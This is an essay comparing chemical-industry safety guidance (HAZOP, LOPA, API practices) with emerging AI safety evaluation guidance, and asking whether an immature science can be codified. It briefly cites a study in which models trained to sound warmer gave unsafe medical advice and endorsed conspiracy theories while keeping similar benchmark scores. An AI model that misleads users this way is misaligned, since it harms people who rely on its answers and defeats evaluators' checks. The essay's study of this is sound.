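# Whether consensus engineering guidance can codify an immature science of AI safety

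## The question and the kinds of guidance

Consensus guidance is a document of recommended practice agreed on by experts or organisations in a field. It becomes binding only when a law, a contract or a court relies on it. Chemical engineers have written such documents since the 1980s. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, government institutes and standards bodies have recently begun to write them for the most capable AI models.

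The two efforts had different starting points. In 2001 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a technical body that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up in 1985, published *Layer of Protection Analysis*. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates, to the nearest power of ten, how often an accident would get past every safeguard in a plant. Several companies had already worked out the method for themselves, used it and published papers about their experience. The book's committee therefore had to collect what its members' employers did, or, in its own words, "to tabulate and present industry practice".

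The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had much less to tabulate when it published its first brief on testing AI models, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, in July 2024. The Forum wrote that the metrology of AI safety, the science of measuring it, was "still relatively immature", and that researchers had "little scientific consensus" to draw on. It made recommendations anyway, based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member companies. The description still held a year and a half later, when the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, called research on measuring AI's capabilities and effects "immature and fragmented".

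Can anyone usefully codify the practices of an immature field, that is, write them down for others to follow? The worry is premature codification, which means writing a practice into guidance before there is good evidence that it works. The practice may then become entrenched, with people continuing to use it because a document prescribes it, even after evidence has accumulated against it.

Three terms from AI recur in the dispute. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing or enabling harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who holds an account. A threat model is a description of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI system.

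### The ladder of documents

Guidance is one level in a hierarchy that runs from a single company's procedures to the law. Formal standards, the next level up, come from recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Document | Whose agreement it needs | Chemical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
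| Company practice | One company's management | LOPA procedures inside individual companies in the 1990s | A developer's frontier AI safety framework |
| Industry guidance | The organisations taking part | The CCPS book on LOPA (2001) | The Frontier Model Forum's evaluation brief (2024) |
| Formal standard | Experts and national standards bodies | IEC 61511, on automatic safety systems in process plants | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI |
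| Regulation | A legislature or public authority | The US Process Safety Management rule (1992) | The EU AI Act |

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's written plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Some documents are hard to place on the ladder. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice text for outside organisations that test models. Governments back it, but it isn't binding, so it belongs beside industry guidance.

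Documents also do not have to appear in order of authority. The US rule on process safety came nine years before the LOPA book, and a draft of IEC 61511 mentioned LOPA in late 1999, while the CCPS committee was still working on the book. The European Union likewise legislated on AI first and left much of the detail to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC.

AI may also need a level of guidance below standards. Manufacturers of shipping containers don't need one, because a standard can give them the dimensions and performance requirements. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, argue that AI standards will need to be supplemented by more detailed technical specifications, because testing methods change faster than standards committees can work. They propose that traditional standards bodies handle settled, "trailing-edge" matters and leave "leading-edge"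 ones to industry consortia and government institutes. Their evidence is 50 interviews with standards experts about fairness in language models, a case they do not present as representative of AI as a whole.

### What consensus means on each rung

Only the formal standards bodies have an official definition. The ISO/IEC vocabulary (2004), confirmed as current in February 2026, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The entry *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It also requires a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile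 conflicting arguments.

Nothing in that definition concerns evidence. A committee can reach consensus on a question nobody knows the answer to, provided that no important party keeps objecting. Under a separate note, which the Croatian standards body HZN reproduces in *Concepts, terms, definitions*, standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". That phrase is now advice about what a good standard should be, but in the vocabulary of ISO (1976) it was part of the definition itself, so a text without such results behind it was, strictly, not a standard.

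An ISO standard requires what ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) calls a "double level of consensus", between market players and between countries. Experts from industry, government and elsewhere first agree on a draft. National committees then form their countries' positions and negotiate, and the member bodies vote.

Industry guidance rests on agreement among a narrower group. The LOPA committee's members came from about a dozen firms, and its peer reviewers were mostly from other companies, with a few from insurers, research institutes and universities. The Frontier Model Forum consulted its own members and promised to include outside researchers' views "where possible". This kind of consensus shows that the participating organisations could accept the text, but not whether anyone else would.

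A company can set its own practice without consensus, so practices differ. CCPS found that companies' LOPA methods varied, although they shared a common core. AI developers' frameworks differ in the risks they cover, in how they define the capability thresholds that trigger action, and in what that action is.

Regulation, the most binding kind of guidance, rests on authority rather than consensus. But a regulation can refer to a voluntary standard or copy its contents. Complying with the standard then becomes part of complying with the law, or grounds for presuming compliance. Standards from CEN and CENELEC will provide grounds for that presumption under the EU AI Act. An agreement among specialists can thus gain legal force without any legislator having examined the evidence for it.

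### Four tests of maturity

"Immature" can mean no more than "new", which gives the author of a guideline little to work with. For someone deciding whether to codify a practice, four questions are more useful:

1. Measurement: can anyone measure the quantity of interest?
2. Repeatability: do different teams get the same result?
3. Prediction: do the results predict events outside the test?
4. Feedback: do people record failures and use them to change the practice?

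Engineers in a chemical plant often want to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it. For a relief valve, they can estimate this by taking valves out of service, testing them and counting the failures. AI evaluators more often want to measure a capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and they have to use a set of questions or tasks as a proxy. This raises the problem of construct validity, which is whether the tasks measure what they are said to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe a common way for a test to fall short, in which a model uses a shortcut to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question and its score overstates its ability. The same difficulty applies to safeguards, and developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful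 behaviour.

Repeatability is easier to check, but the evidence on both sides is thin. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers claims "fairly reproducible results" for basic LOPA in its notice for the book *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013). This is weaker support than a trial in which two teams analyse the same plant. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum warned in 2024 that small differences in the wording of a prompt can produce large differences in a score. The results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, depend even more on the people who do it, as well as on their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that the method can give reproducible results at all.

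A repeatable test may still fail to predict how a model will behave. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so anyone relying on the benchmark would have missed the change.

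Chemical engineers also have trouble with prediction. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that users often take a failure probability from a published list and never check it against their own equipment. The reliability of a relief valve is very different in clean gas than in acid, so a figure that is right on average can be badly wrong for a particular plant. The criticism is harder to dismiss because Bridges and Dowell are two of LOPA's originators.

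They also criticize how few near misses the industry reports. They estimate that a plant should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, and that the actual ratio is about two. The figure comes from Bridges's earlier papers, the latest from 2012, so it may be out of date. Still, the industry has had decades to build a reporting habit, while AI developers have had a few years. Platforms for reporting AI incidents exist, and several governments have begun to introduce reporting rules, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring still makes it hard to tell how well current practices reduce risk.

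The chemical industry did not pass all four tests before it codified LOPA, and according to LOPA's originators it still does not. It differs from AI most in measurement. A plant manager who doubts the guidance's figure for a valve can have the valve tested and discover that the figure was wrong for that plant, but an evaluator has no comparable way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability to build a weapon.

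A method can also pass one of these tests and fail another. A benchmark with a fixed answer key can return nearly the same score to every team that runs it and still measure the wrong thing. Guidance that standardised its use would improve repeatability without correcting what it measures. Rule-makers have already started to ask for more than repeatability. The International Network notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold under real conditions) and reproducibility.

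### Agreement, correctness and correction

In arguments over codification, people often conflate three questions: whether a group can agree on a text, whether the agreed text is right, and whether anyone can correct it later.

Recent experience suggests that limited agreement on AI evaluation is possible. Members of the International Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached what NIST (2026), the US standards agency, called a "preliminary consensus". The Network's best-practice text followed seven months later. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers, and assumes the tester is using existing tests. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. On other matters the members agree on the aim but lack a method. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security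 Institute (UK AISI) reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, though the science was "yet to settle" on how.

Consensus does not guarantee correctness. In the front matter of the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures* (2008), the institute, the committee members and their employers all decline to warrant that the contents are correct or accurate, and they leave the user legally responsible for the consequences. Such clauses are routine, but this one accurately reflects what consensus can deliver, which is a text that competent people have examined and were willing to publish.

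A wrong provision does limited harm if someone notices and corrects it quickly. But correction has been slow. CCPS commissioned a further book in 2007, partly to remedy misuse of LOPA, and published it in 2015. By then many companies had settled into bad habits, some of which Bridges and colleagues describe as "engrained" across the industry. According to the consultancy Primatech, the IEC took 15 years to replace the first edition of its standard on hazard and operability studies, another method for finding dangers in a plant design. Such delays are tolerable where the technology changes slowly, but AI developers replace their leading models several times in that span.

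The two main options in an immature field are to write guidance now, label it provisional and revise it as evidence comes in, or to put the effort into research and wait until the science can support firm recommendations. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting and waiting an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while delay can leave society exposed to serious harm.

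## How HAZOP and LOPA became chemical industry guidance

The Center for Chemical Process Safety was founded less than four months after the Bhopal disaster. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Methyl isocyanate is a volatile and very toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. More than 40 tons escaped into the poor districts around the plant. Close to 3,800 people died almost at once, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), and thousands more died later or suffered lasting injuries.

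The plant had four defences against such a release. The refrigeration that would have slowed the reaction was in another part of the plant. The scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas, was off, though it may have caught a little. The flare tower, which should have burned the rest, was out of service because of corroded pipes, and the water curtain was too small for a leak that large. The council treats serious flaws in the plant's management as a root cause, so the four defences shared a weakness that an engineer counting them on a drawing would have missed.

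In February 1985, 17 leaders of the chemical industry asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers to organise a joint effort against catastrophic accidents. The institute formed the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) on 23 March, and the center had 39 companies as charter members by the end of the year, according to its *2012 Annual Report* (2012). An early task force proposed guidelines on only three subjects: hazard evaluation, the bulk storage and transport of toxic or reactive materials, and operating procedures and training. Scott Berger, the executive director in 2012, described the 1985 vision of good hazard evaluation and emergency planning as "relatively primitive". CCPS did not publish a full model of safety management, with twelve elements, until 1989.

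Thomas Carmody, the first director of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, came from Union Carbide. He had no background in process safety and relied on the member companies' specialists, according to the center's dedication to him in a later edition of its first book. In 1990 he described the organisation's output as practices, "not standards". The companies that paid for the work and lent their experts had to be satisfied with each text, but no plant had to follow it.

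The research institute Battelle prepared that first book, *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*, and CCPS could publish it quickly because the methods already existed. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British company, had begun work about twenty years earlier on what became the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP.

### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP is a systematic search for ways in which a plant could depart from its design. The team usually has at least five people, among them a leader, someone to keep the record, a design engineer and an operator. They need to know the plant well: ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, specifies a team from several disciplines with substantial experience of the system. Working from detailed drawings, the team goes through these steps:

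1. Choose a section of the plant, such as one vessel or one length of pipe.
2. State the design intent, meaning what that section should do and under what conditions.
3. Combine a guide word with a physical quantity, such as flow, pressure or temperature, to produce a deviation. The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than".
4. For each deviation that could really occur, record the causes, the consequences and the safeguards already in place.
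5. Decide whether those safeguards are enough. If they are not, record an action and the person who must carry it out.
6. Repeat with the other guide words and quantities, then move to the next section.

Suppose that two chemicals react in a vessel and give off heat, and that water runs through a jacket around the vessel to carry the heat away. A controller measures the temperature in the reactor and opens or closes a valve on the water line. The design intent for that line is to deliver enough cold water to hold the reactor at 80 °C. The guide word "no", applied to flow, produces one row of the record:

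| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow of cooling water | Temperature controller fails and closes the valve; pump stops; strainer blocks | Reactor heats up, reaction speeds up, pressure rises and the vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm, after which an operator stops the feed of chemicals; relief valve | Process engineer to confirm that the relief valve is large enough for a reaction without cooling |

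Anyone who knew the plant would probably have thought of a loss of cooling, but the other guide words lead the team to cases that nobody would otherwise have raised. "More flow" can be dangerous even though it sounds harmless, because the chemicals in an overcooled reactor may stop reacting and accumulate, then react all at once when the temperature recovers. "Reverse flow" prompts the team to ask whether the reactor's contents could leak into the jacket and travel back into the plant's water system.

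A HAZOP team needs around 40 meetings to cover a medium-sized plant, which has about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping. Crawley (2018), a co-author of the British guide to the method, warns in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that a team can become mentally fatigued in less than five minutes, and advises the leader to stop when this happens, even halfway through a section. Crawley also expects the leader to notice a raised eyebrow or a hesitant "errr" and draw that person into the discussion. Much of the skill involves reading people in this way, which is hard to write into a procedure.

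### From one phenol plant to a national guide

ICI's first motive was largely commercial. The company was building much larger plants in the early 1960s, and some of them performed badly. One para-xylene unit took about three years to reach full capacity. Later in the decade, ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up.

Three people met three days a week for four months to review the design of a new phenol plant. They started with critical examination, a technique from the study of working methods in which a team questions every step of a job and looks for alternatives. During the work they began to look for deviations instead. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1963 or 1964. Crawley gives 1964, and says the fully developed method was first tried in 1968, on a boiler plant.

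Safety became a stronger motive in 1968. The fatal accident rate in the ICI division where the method began had worsened over ten years, and that year the division appointed Trevor Kletz as its first technical safety adviser (Ward, 2023, *In Memory of Trevor Kletz*). Kletz became the method's best-known advocate, although others had devised it.

Few engineers outside ICI knew of HAZOP until 1974. On 1 June of that year, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. A one-week course on the method soon afterwards was fully booked, as were its successors over the next few years. H. G. Lawley of ICI published the first paper on HAZOP in the open literature, also in 1974. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, published a guide in 1977. According to Lihou (1990), the association based it on a report by two ICI engineers, Knowlton and Shipley.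 ICI's internal method thus became national guidance nine years after the first full trial and, if Crawley's date is right, thirteen years after the phenol study.

The guide spread the procedure faster than people learned to use it well. According to Crawley, many people in the 1980s led studies after only a few days' exposure to the method. Some teams overlooked hazards because they examined batch processes, in which operators carry out a sequence of separate steps, as if they ran continuously. Others applied every guide word to every quantity, even where the combination was meaningless, and team members objected when a leader sensibly left one out. Some companies considered the study complete when the meetings ended and did not follow up on the actions.

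The Institution of Chemical Engineers published a fuller guide in 2000, 23 years after the first. It drew on a survey of companies and took two years to write. The guide advised leaders to work out in advance which combinations of guide word and quantity made sense for their process, and it set out the skills that a leader, a recorder and a team member needed. A second edition in 2008 added a chapter on plants under computer control. A third, in 2015, paid more attention to human factors after a fatal accident at a batch plant where workers were following a written procedure. A HAZOP run on a procedure for that edition found that the procedure itself was dangerous.

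### How LOPA puts a number on the safeguards

The team that studied the cooling water found two safeguards against a burst reactor, an alarm and a relief valve, but it still has to decide whether two are enough. Before LOPA, companies sometimes settled such questions by "the loudness or persistence of an individual", according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's 2001 book on the method.

Numerical risk analysis, a more rigorous way of deciding, already existed. It began in the nuclear industry in the 1960s, and ICI was the first company to apply it to chemical processes, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016). But a full analysis takes a lot of work, and some of the companies that developed LOPA wanted a quick calculation to show which accidents needed that much analysis.

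The calculation starts with an initiating event, the failure or error that begins the sequence, and estimates how often it occurs. The analyst multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. In the reactor example, suppose that the temperature controller fails and shuts off the water once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The alarm and the operator's response together fail one time in ten (0.1), and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred (0.01). Then:

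0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one burst in 10,000 years of operation. If the company's limit for an accident this serious is 0.00001 a year, the estimated rate is ten times the limit, and the plant needs one more layer with a failure probability of 0.1. That layer could be an automatic system with its own temperature sensor that stops the feed of chemicals when the reactor overheats.

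Analysts sometimes add further factors, such as the probability that a leak ignites or that someone is standing nearby. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *CHEF Manual* (2020) gives an example in which an overfilled tank releases 1,500 kilograms of toxic acrylonitrile near an occupied building. The level controller fails 0.1 times a year. Three layers of protection follow, with their probabilities of failure in parentheses: a shut-off triggered by a high liquid level (0.01), a gas detector that closes a valve (0.1), and an alarm that leads to the shutdown of the building's ventilation (0.1). Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.00001 a year, exactly the limit that the example sets for an accident with up to three deaths. The estimate is cautious because the analyst assumes that people are always in the path of the gas.

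All these figures are approximate. The manual gives the example of a tank that can overflow in two ways, each 0.1 times a year, so the protection layers they share face 0.2 demands a year. Analysts usually ignore the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 because they work to the nearest power of ten and rely on conservative assumptions elsewhere to cover it. The arithmetic is not precise enough for a company to treat 0.00009 a year as a pass and 0.00011 as a failure.

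### When a safeguard counts

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm in the reactor example reads the same sensor as the controller. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller reduces the cooling and the alarm stays silent. The alarm's failure probability is then 1, not 0.1. If every controller failure began in the sensor, the burst frequency would be 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times the original estimate.

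Physically separate devices can also fail together. An ICI safety newsletter, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) has put online, describes a relief valve whose designer assumed that two non-return valves in series would keep liquid from flowing back into a vessel. Both valves corroded, and liquid flowed back. Suppose each valve fails one time in a hundred demands. If the failures were independent, both valves would fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each valve's failures come from corrosion that disables both, the pair fails about once in 1,000. The same reasoning applies to Bhopal, where four defences with a failure probability of 0.1 each would have cut the risk by a factor of 10,000 if they had failed independently.

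LOPA therefore has strict rules for what may count as an independent protection layer. The committee that wrote the 2001 book grouped them under three headings:

- **Effectiveness.** The layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself, and in time. A relief valve that is large enough for a fire may be too small for a backflow of liquid, and then it earns no credit in the backflow case.
- **Independence.** Neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer may disable it.
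- **Auditability.** Someone must be able to inspect, test and check the records of the layer to confirm that it works as the analyst assumed.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety currently lists seven attributes of a protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Access security limits who can disable or alter a layer after the analysis, and management of change means that someone reviews and records each alteration.

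Safeguards that fail these rules can still be worth having, but the analyst leaves them out of the calculation. A fire brigade may well limit the damage from a burst reactor, but it would not prevent the burst, so the analyst cannot multiply the burst frequency by the chance that the brigade fails to arrive.

Even the strict version allows some dependence between safeguards. The Center for Chemical Process Safety acknowledges in its manual that absolute independence "is not truly achievable", because a plant's safeguards generally share electricity, maintenance staff, calibration instruments and suppliers. Its rule is that any remaining dependence should be too small to matter statistically. Analysts can apply this rule to a shared sensor, which appears on a drawing, but it is much harder to apply to a maintenance team that makes the same mistake on every device it services.

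### From company methods to the 2001 book

In the late 1980s the US chemical manufacturers' association recommended "sufficient layers of protection" in its code of practice but gave no method for deciding what was sufficient. In 1993 a CCPS book on automation outlined a method for setting the reliability of automatic shutdown systems. Dowell, at Rohm and Haas, and Bridges, at ARCO Chemical and the consultancy JBF Associates, introduced LOPA in the mid-1990s, according to the conference abstract *LOPA* (2019).

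Some of LOPA's originators wanted it as a defence against standards written by others. Bridges (2014), in *Lessons Learned from Application of LOPA throughout the Process Lifecycle*, recalls that some early standards for automatic shutdown systems, drafted inside chemical companies and at the Instrument Society of America, would have set a minimum reliability based on the severity of the accident, with little regard for the plant's other safeguards. A company with a good relief valve might have had to install an expensive shutdown system it did not need. With LOPA, it could show that its existing safeguards already brought the risk below its limit.

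Companies had a financial interest in that result. They also had an engineering argument, since unnecessary shutdown systems sometimes stop a plant for no reason, and accidents can happen while it restarts. Bridges reports that most of the arbitrary requirements later disappeared. In this case the premature rule came first, and later guidance helped correct it.

The companies began publishing papers on LOPA in 1997. That October, participants at a CCPS conference in Atlanta agreed that someone should write a book about the method, and CCPS assembled the committee the next year.

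The committee found that companies used different criteria for acceptable risk. Some set limits on the frequency of deaths, some on the frequency of fires, and others specified a number of protection layers or a maximum frequency for releases of a given size. The committee set out the steps the companies had in common, including how to define an accident scenario, when to count a safeguard and how to do the calculation. It then showed how different companies had set their own limits, without endorsing any of them. Two companies could therefore follow the common procedure correctly and reach different decisions about the same reactor.

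| Stage | HAZOP | LOPA |
|---|---|---|
| First study or forerunner | 1963 or 1964, ICI's phenol plant | 1993, CCPS book on automation |
| Developed method in use | 1968 | Mid-1990s |
| First papers in the open literature | 1974 | 1997 |
| Published guidance | 1977 | 2001 |

LOPA took eight years to go from forerunner to guidance, compared with thirteen for HAZOP. LOPA's developers had a head start because they were simplifying numerical methods that engineers had used for decades and could draw on existing equipment failure data.

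### What the engineers knew at the time

The two methods needed different evidence. A HAZOP team can ask what would happen if the cooling water stopped without knowing how often pumps fail. So HAZOP in 1977 barely depended on measurement, the first of the four tests of maturity. The team did need a settled design and enough chemistry and physics to trace a deviation to its consequences. It could calculate how fast an uncooled reactor would heat up, and the answer would be the same the following year. Someone writing a similar search procedure for AI could manage without failure statistics, but would need a substitute for that physics.

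LOPA needs numbers, and by 2001 engineers could take failure rates for valves, pumps and instruments from industry databases or their own maintenance records. The figures for human error were less certain. The chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm depends on training, the time available and what else is happening in the control room, but a default value of 0.1 covers all these conditions. Dependence between layers was even harder to quantify, which is one reason the committee wrote rules to exclude it instead of estimating it.

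HAZOP's repeatability looked weak in 1977 and for long afterwards. Guide words ensure that two teams ask similar questions, but the answers depend on who is on each team and how well the leader draws out its members. LOPA's fixed rules and default values leave less to the individual, and one aim of its developers was to make judgements consistent within an organisation. The rules can make two analysts agree on the arithmetic for a given accident, but they do less to ensure that both chose the right accident to examine, because LOPA takes its scenarios from a HAZOP or a similar study.

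Evidence that HAZOP predicts real accidents comes mostly from individual cases. In 1984 a study of drilling on the Clyde oil platform showed that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, so the engineers made the seal deeper. Crawley points out that on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which had an off-the-shelf degasser, a surge did blow out the seal and released gas into the drilling area. The prediction is impressive, but Crawley advocates HAZOP and chose the example, which doesn't show how many hazards HAZOP teams miss.

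Crawley also describes the collapse of a water tank on another offshore platform. Water had collected in the vent line and sealed it, so a vacuum formed. Investigators found this cause only when they applied guide words to the drawings. Crawley says an ordinary HAZOP would "probably not" have caught the problem before the accident.

LOPA has a different problem with prediction, because the frequencies it estimates are too low to check on any one plant. If the example reactor ran for thirty years without a burst, a statistician could rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only frequencies above about 0.1 a year, which is a thousand times the estimate. Even a thousand identical reactors would need a decade to accumulate 10,000 years of operation, in which the estimate implies one burst. Observing none, or three, would not settle whether the estimate was right.

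The individual factors are easier to check, and not only for relief valves. A controller that fails once in ten years will fail several times over the life of a plant. The strongest argument for including LOPA in guidance is that it replaces one frequency that nobody can observe with several quantities that people can. People can't observe in the same way whether the factors are independent, and a mistake about this can outweigh the benefit of carefully testing every valve.

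Some feedback was available for both methods when they were published. ICI circulated accounts of its own failures, such as the one about the non-return valves, and Flixborough and Bhopal gave the industry public examples. The LOPA guidance drew on the experience of several companies, whereas the 1977 guide to HAZOP drew heavily on one. But neither the number of HAZOPs in circulation nor the number of companies using LOPA could show how many accidents the methods had prevented. That would have required comparing similar plants with and without them.

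The originators of LOPA expected analysts to use it on between 1 and 5 per cent of the scenarios that a HAZOP or similar study uncovered, usually after the team had finished its meetings. Companies went on to use it far more often. Bridges, who helped originate this numerical method, still considers the qualitative judgement of an experienced team the best way to assess most risks.

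## Checking the evidence behind a practice: five chemical cases

Engineers published HAZOP and LOPA without proof that either method prevented accidents, but both at least make people look for hazards. Guidance can do more harm when it marks a condition as safe. The oil and chemical industries have published such guidance too, and five cases suggest how a drafter can check the evidence for a practice before writing it down.

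### The Nelson curves

In 1970 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice (RP) 941, on choosing steel for equipment that holds hot hydrogen. At high temperature and pressure, hydrogen atoms can enter steel and react with the carbon in it to form methane. The methane opens tiny fissures, which may join into cracks. RP 941 contains a graph of temperature against hydrogen partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen. Each type of steel has its own line, called a Nelson curve. Engineers considered a vessel safe from this damage if it operated below the curve for its steel.

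On 2 April 2010, a carbon steel heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The hydrogen and naphtha inside, at more than 500 °F (260 °C), ignited and killed seven workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found that hydrogen had severely weakened the steel. The CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) estimated that the part that burst had operated below the Nelson curve. The coldest damaged part had operated up to 120 °F (67 °C) below it.

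API had based the curves on failures that refineries chose to report, often with poorly defined operating conditions. The curves therefore separate conditions with reported damage from conditions with no reports. Some companies may have had damage on the "safe" side without noticing, because the fissures can be microscopic and few inspectors have the skill to find them. Others may have noticed damage and not reported it. Tesoro did not report its failure to API, according to slides from the CSB's *Tesoro Listening Session* (2014).

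The curves also ignored stress, the type of weld and the vessel's time in service, all of which affect the damage. API knew about these problems. In a 2008 technical report, it warned engineers not to expect a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and described predictions of equipment life as "on shaky grounds". It added that refineries were running equipment closer to the curves for economic reasons. Even so, API did not issue a new curve for carbon steel until 2016.

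The Board's own evidence has a weakness. Tesoro had not measured the conditions inside the exchanger, so investigators reconstructed them with a computer model that relied on assumptions about how deposits had built up on the tubes. The model covered only 2007 to 2010, but the exchanger was about 38 years old, and hotter operation in earlier decades could have caused some of the damage. Reports from other refineries make the case against the curve much stronger. The Board learned of at least eight incidents at ExxonMobil, Valero, Shell and ConocoPhillips in which hydrogen had reportedly damaged carbon steel below the curve.

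Tesoro had also based its own rules on the curve. It required an inspection for hydrogen damage only if a vessel came within 25 °F or 25 pounds per square inch of the curve. Its consultants relied mainly on the exchanger's design temperatures, and RP 941 did not require them to check the actual ones. RP 941 used "should" 27 times and "shall", the word for a requirement, once. A newer API method took time in service into account but depended on the same inputs. When the Board's investigators entered the design conditions and 38 years of service, the method rated the exchanger's susceptibility as low.

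In 2014 the Board asked API to prohibit carbon steel above 400 °F (204 °C) where the hydrogen partial pressure exceeded 50 pounds per square inch, and to require companies to verify operating conditions. API's February 2016 edition did neither. It added a separate curve for carbon steel that had not been heat-treated after welding, the kind that had failed at Anacortes and in the other recent cases. When API placed this curve, it took into account the other companies' failures but not the conditions the Board had estimated at Anacortes, some of which fall below the new curve as well.

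API replied that companies design equipment with a 50 °F margin below the curves. But RP 941 did not state that figure, and the margin did not apply to old equipment, which is most likely to have accumulated damage. In July 2016 the Board closed its recommendation as "Unacceptable Action", according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

The problem here was the data. Before copying such a boundary into guidance, a drafter should find out who supplied the data points and whether they measured the conditions or assumed them. The drafter should also ask how a committee would learn of a failure on the safe side of the line, since API had to rely on companies that had just had such a failure to report it voluntarily.

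### Trailers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, flammable liquid overfilled a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery, flowed into a drum with an open stack and shot into the air. The resulting explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion* reports that all 15 were in or around trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum.

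Companies widely used API's existing guidance on where to place buildings in a plant, RP 752, to meet a federal requirement. It let each company define its own criteria for risk and occupancy, and it did not prohibit trailers near dangerous equipment. According to EHS Today's *In Wake of BP Tragedy, CSB Calls for Safer Placement of Trailers*, BP had decided that trailers used for short periods posed little or no danger to the people inside, and had approved their location.

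The scope of the guidance was at fault because it left the most important question to the user. The LOPA book similarly describes companies' limits on risk without endorsing any of them. A committee can agree on a text more easily if it leaves such decisions open, but a company can then comply with the text and still put people in danger.

Before issuing its final report, the Board asked API to set minimum safe distances for trailers within 12 months. API produced a draft of RP 753, a new document on portable buildings, in December 2006. The Board replied that trailers rarely, if ever, need to be near hazardous areas. The following April, a Board representative told a conference that the draft would still not protect workers enough, as Occupational Health and Safety's *CSB Calls for Revised Guidelines on Siting Refinery Trailers* (2007) reported. The final version banned lightweight wooden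 trailers from hazardous areas and required a safety analysis for every occupied portable building. The Board accepted it in March 2008.

This correction needed no new science, because a company can put a trailer somewhere else. A drafter can look for similar gaps by reading a draft as a company that wants to change nothing would. If that company could comply by deciding for itself that the hazard is small, the provision needs a limit set by someone else.

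### Reactive chemicals outside the lists

Runaway reactions, in which heat speeds up a reaction that then gives off more heat, exposed a different gap in scope. One burst a vessel at a Morton International plant in New Jersey in 1998 and prompted the CSB to study such accidents across the United States. It published the results in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002).

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001. They killed 108 people, according to *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a presentation by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. More than half involved chemicals not covered by the process safety rules of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the CSB's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*.

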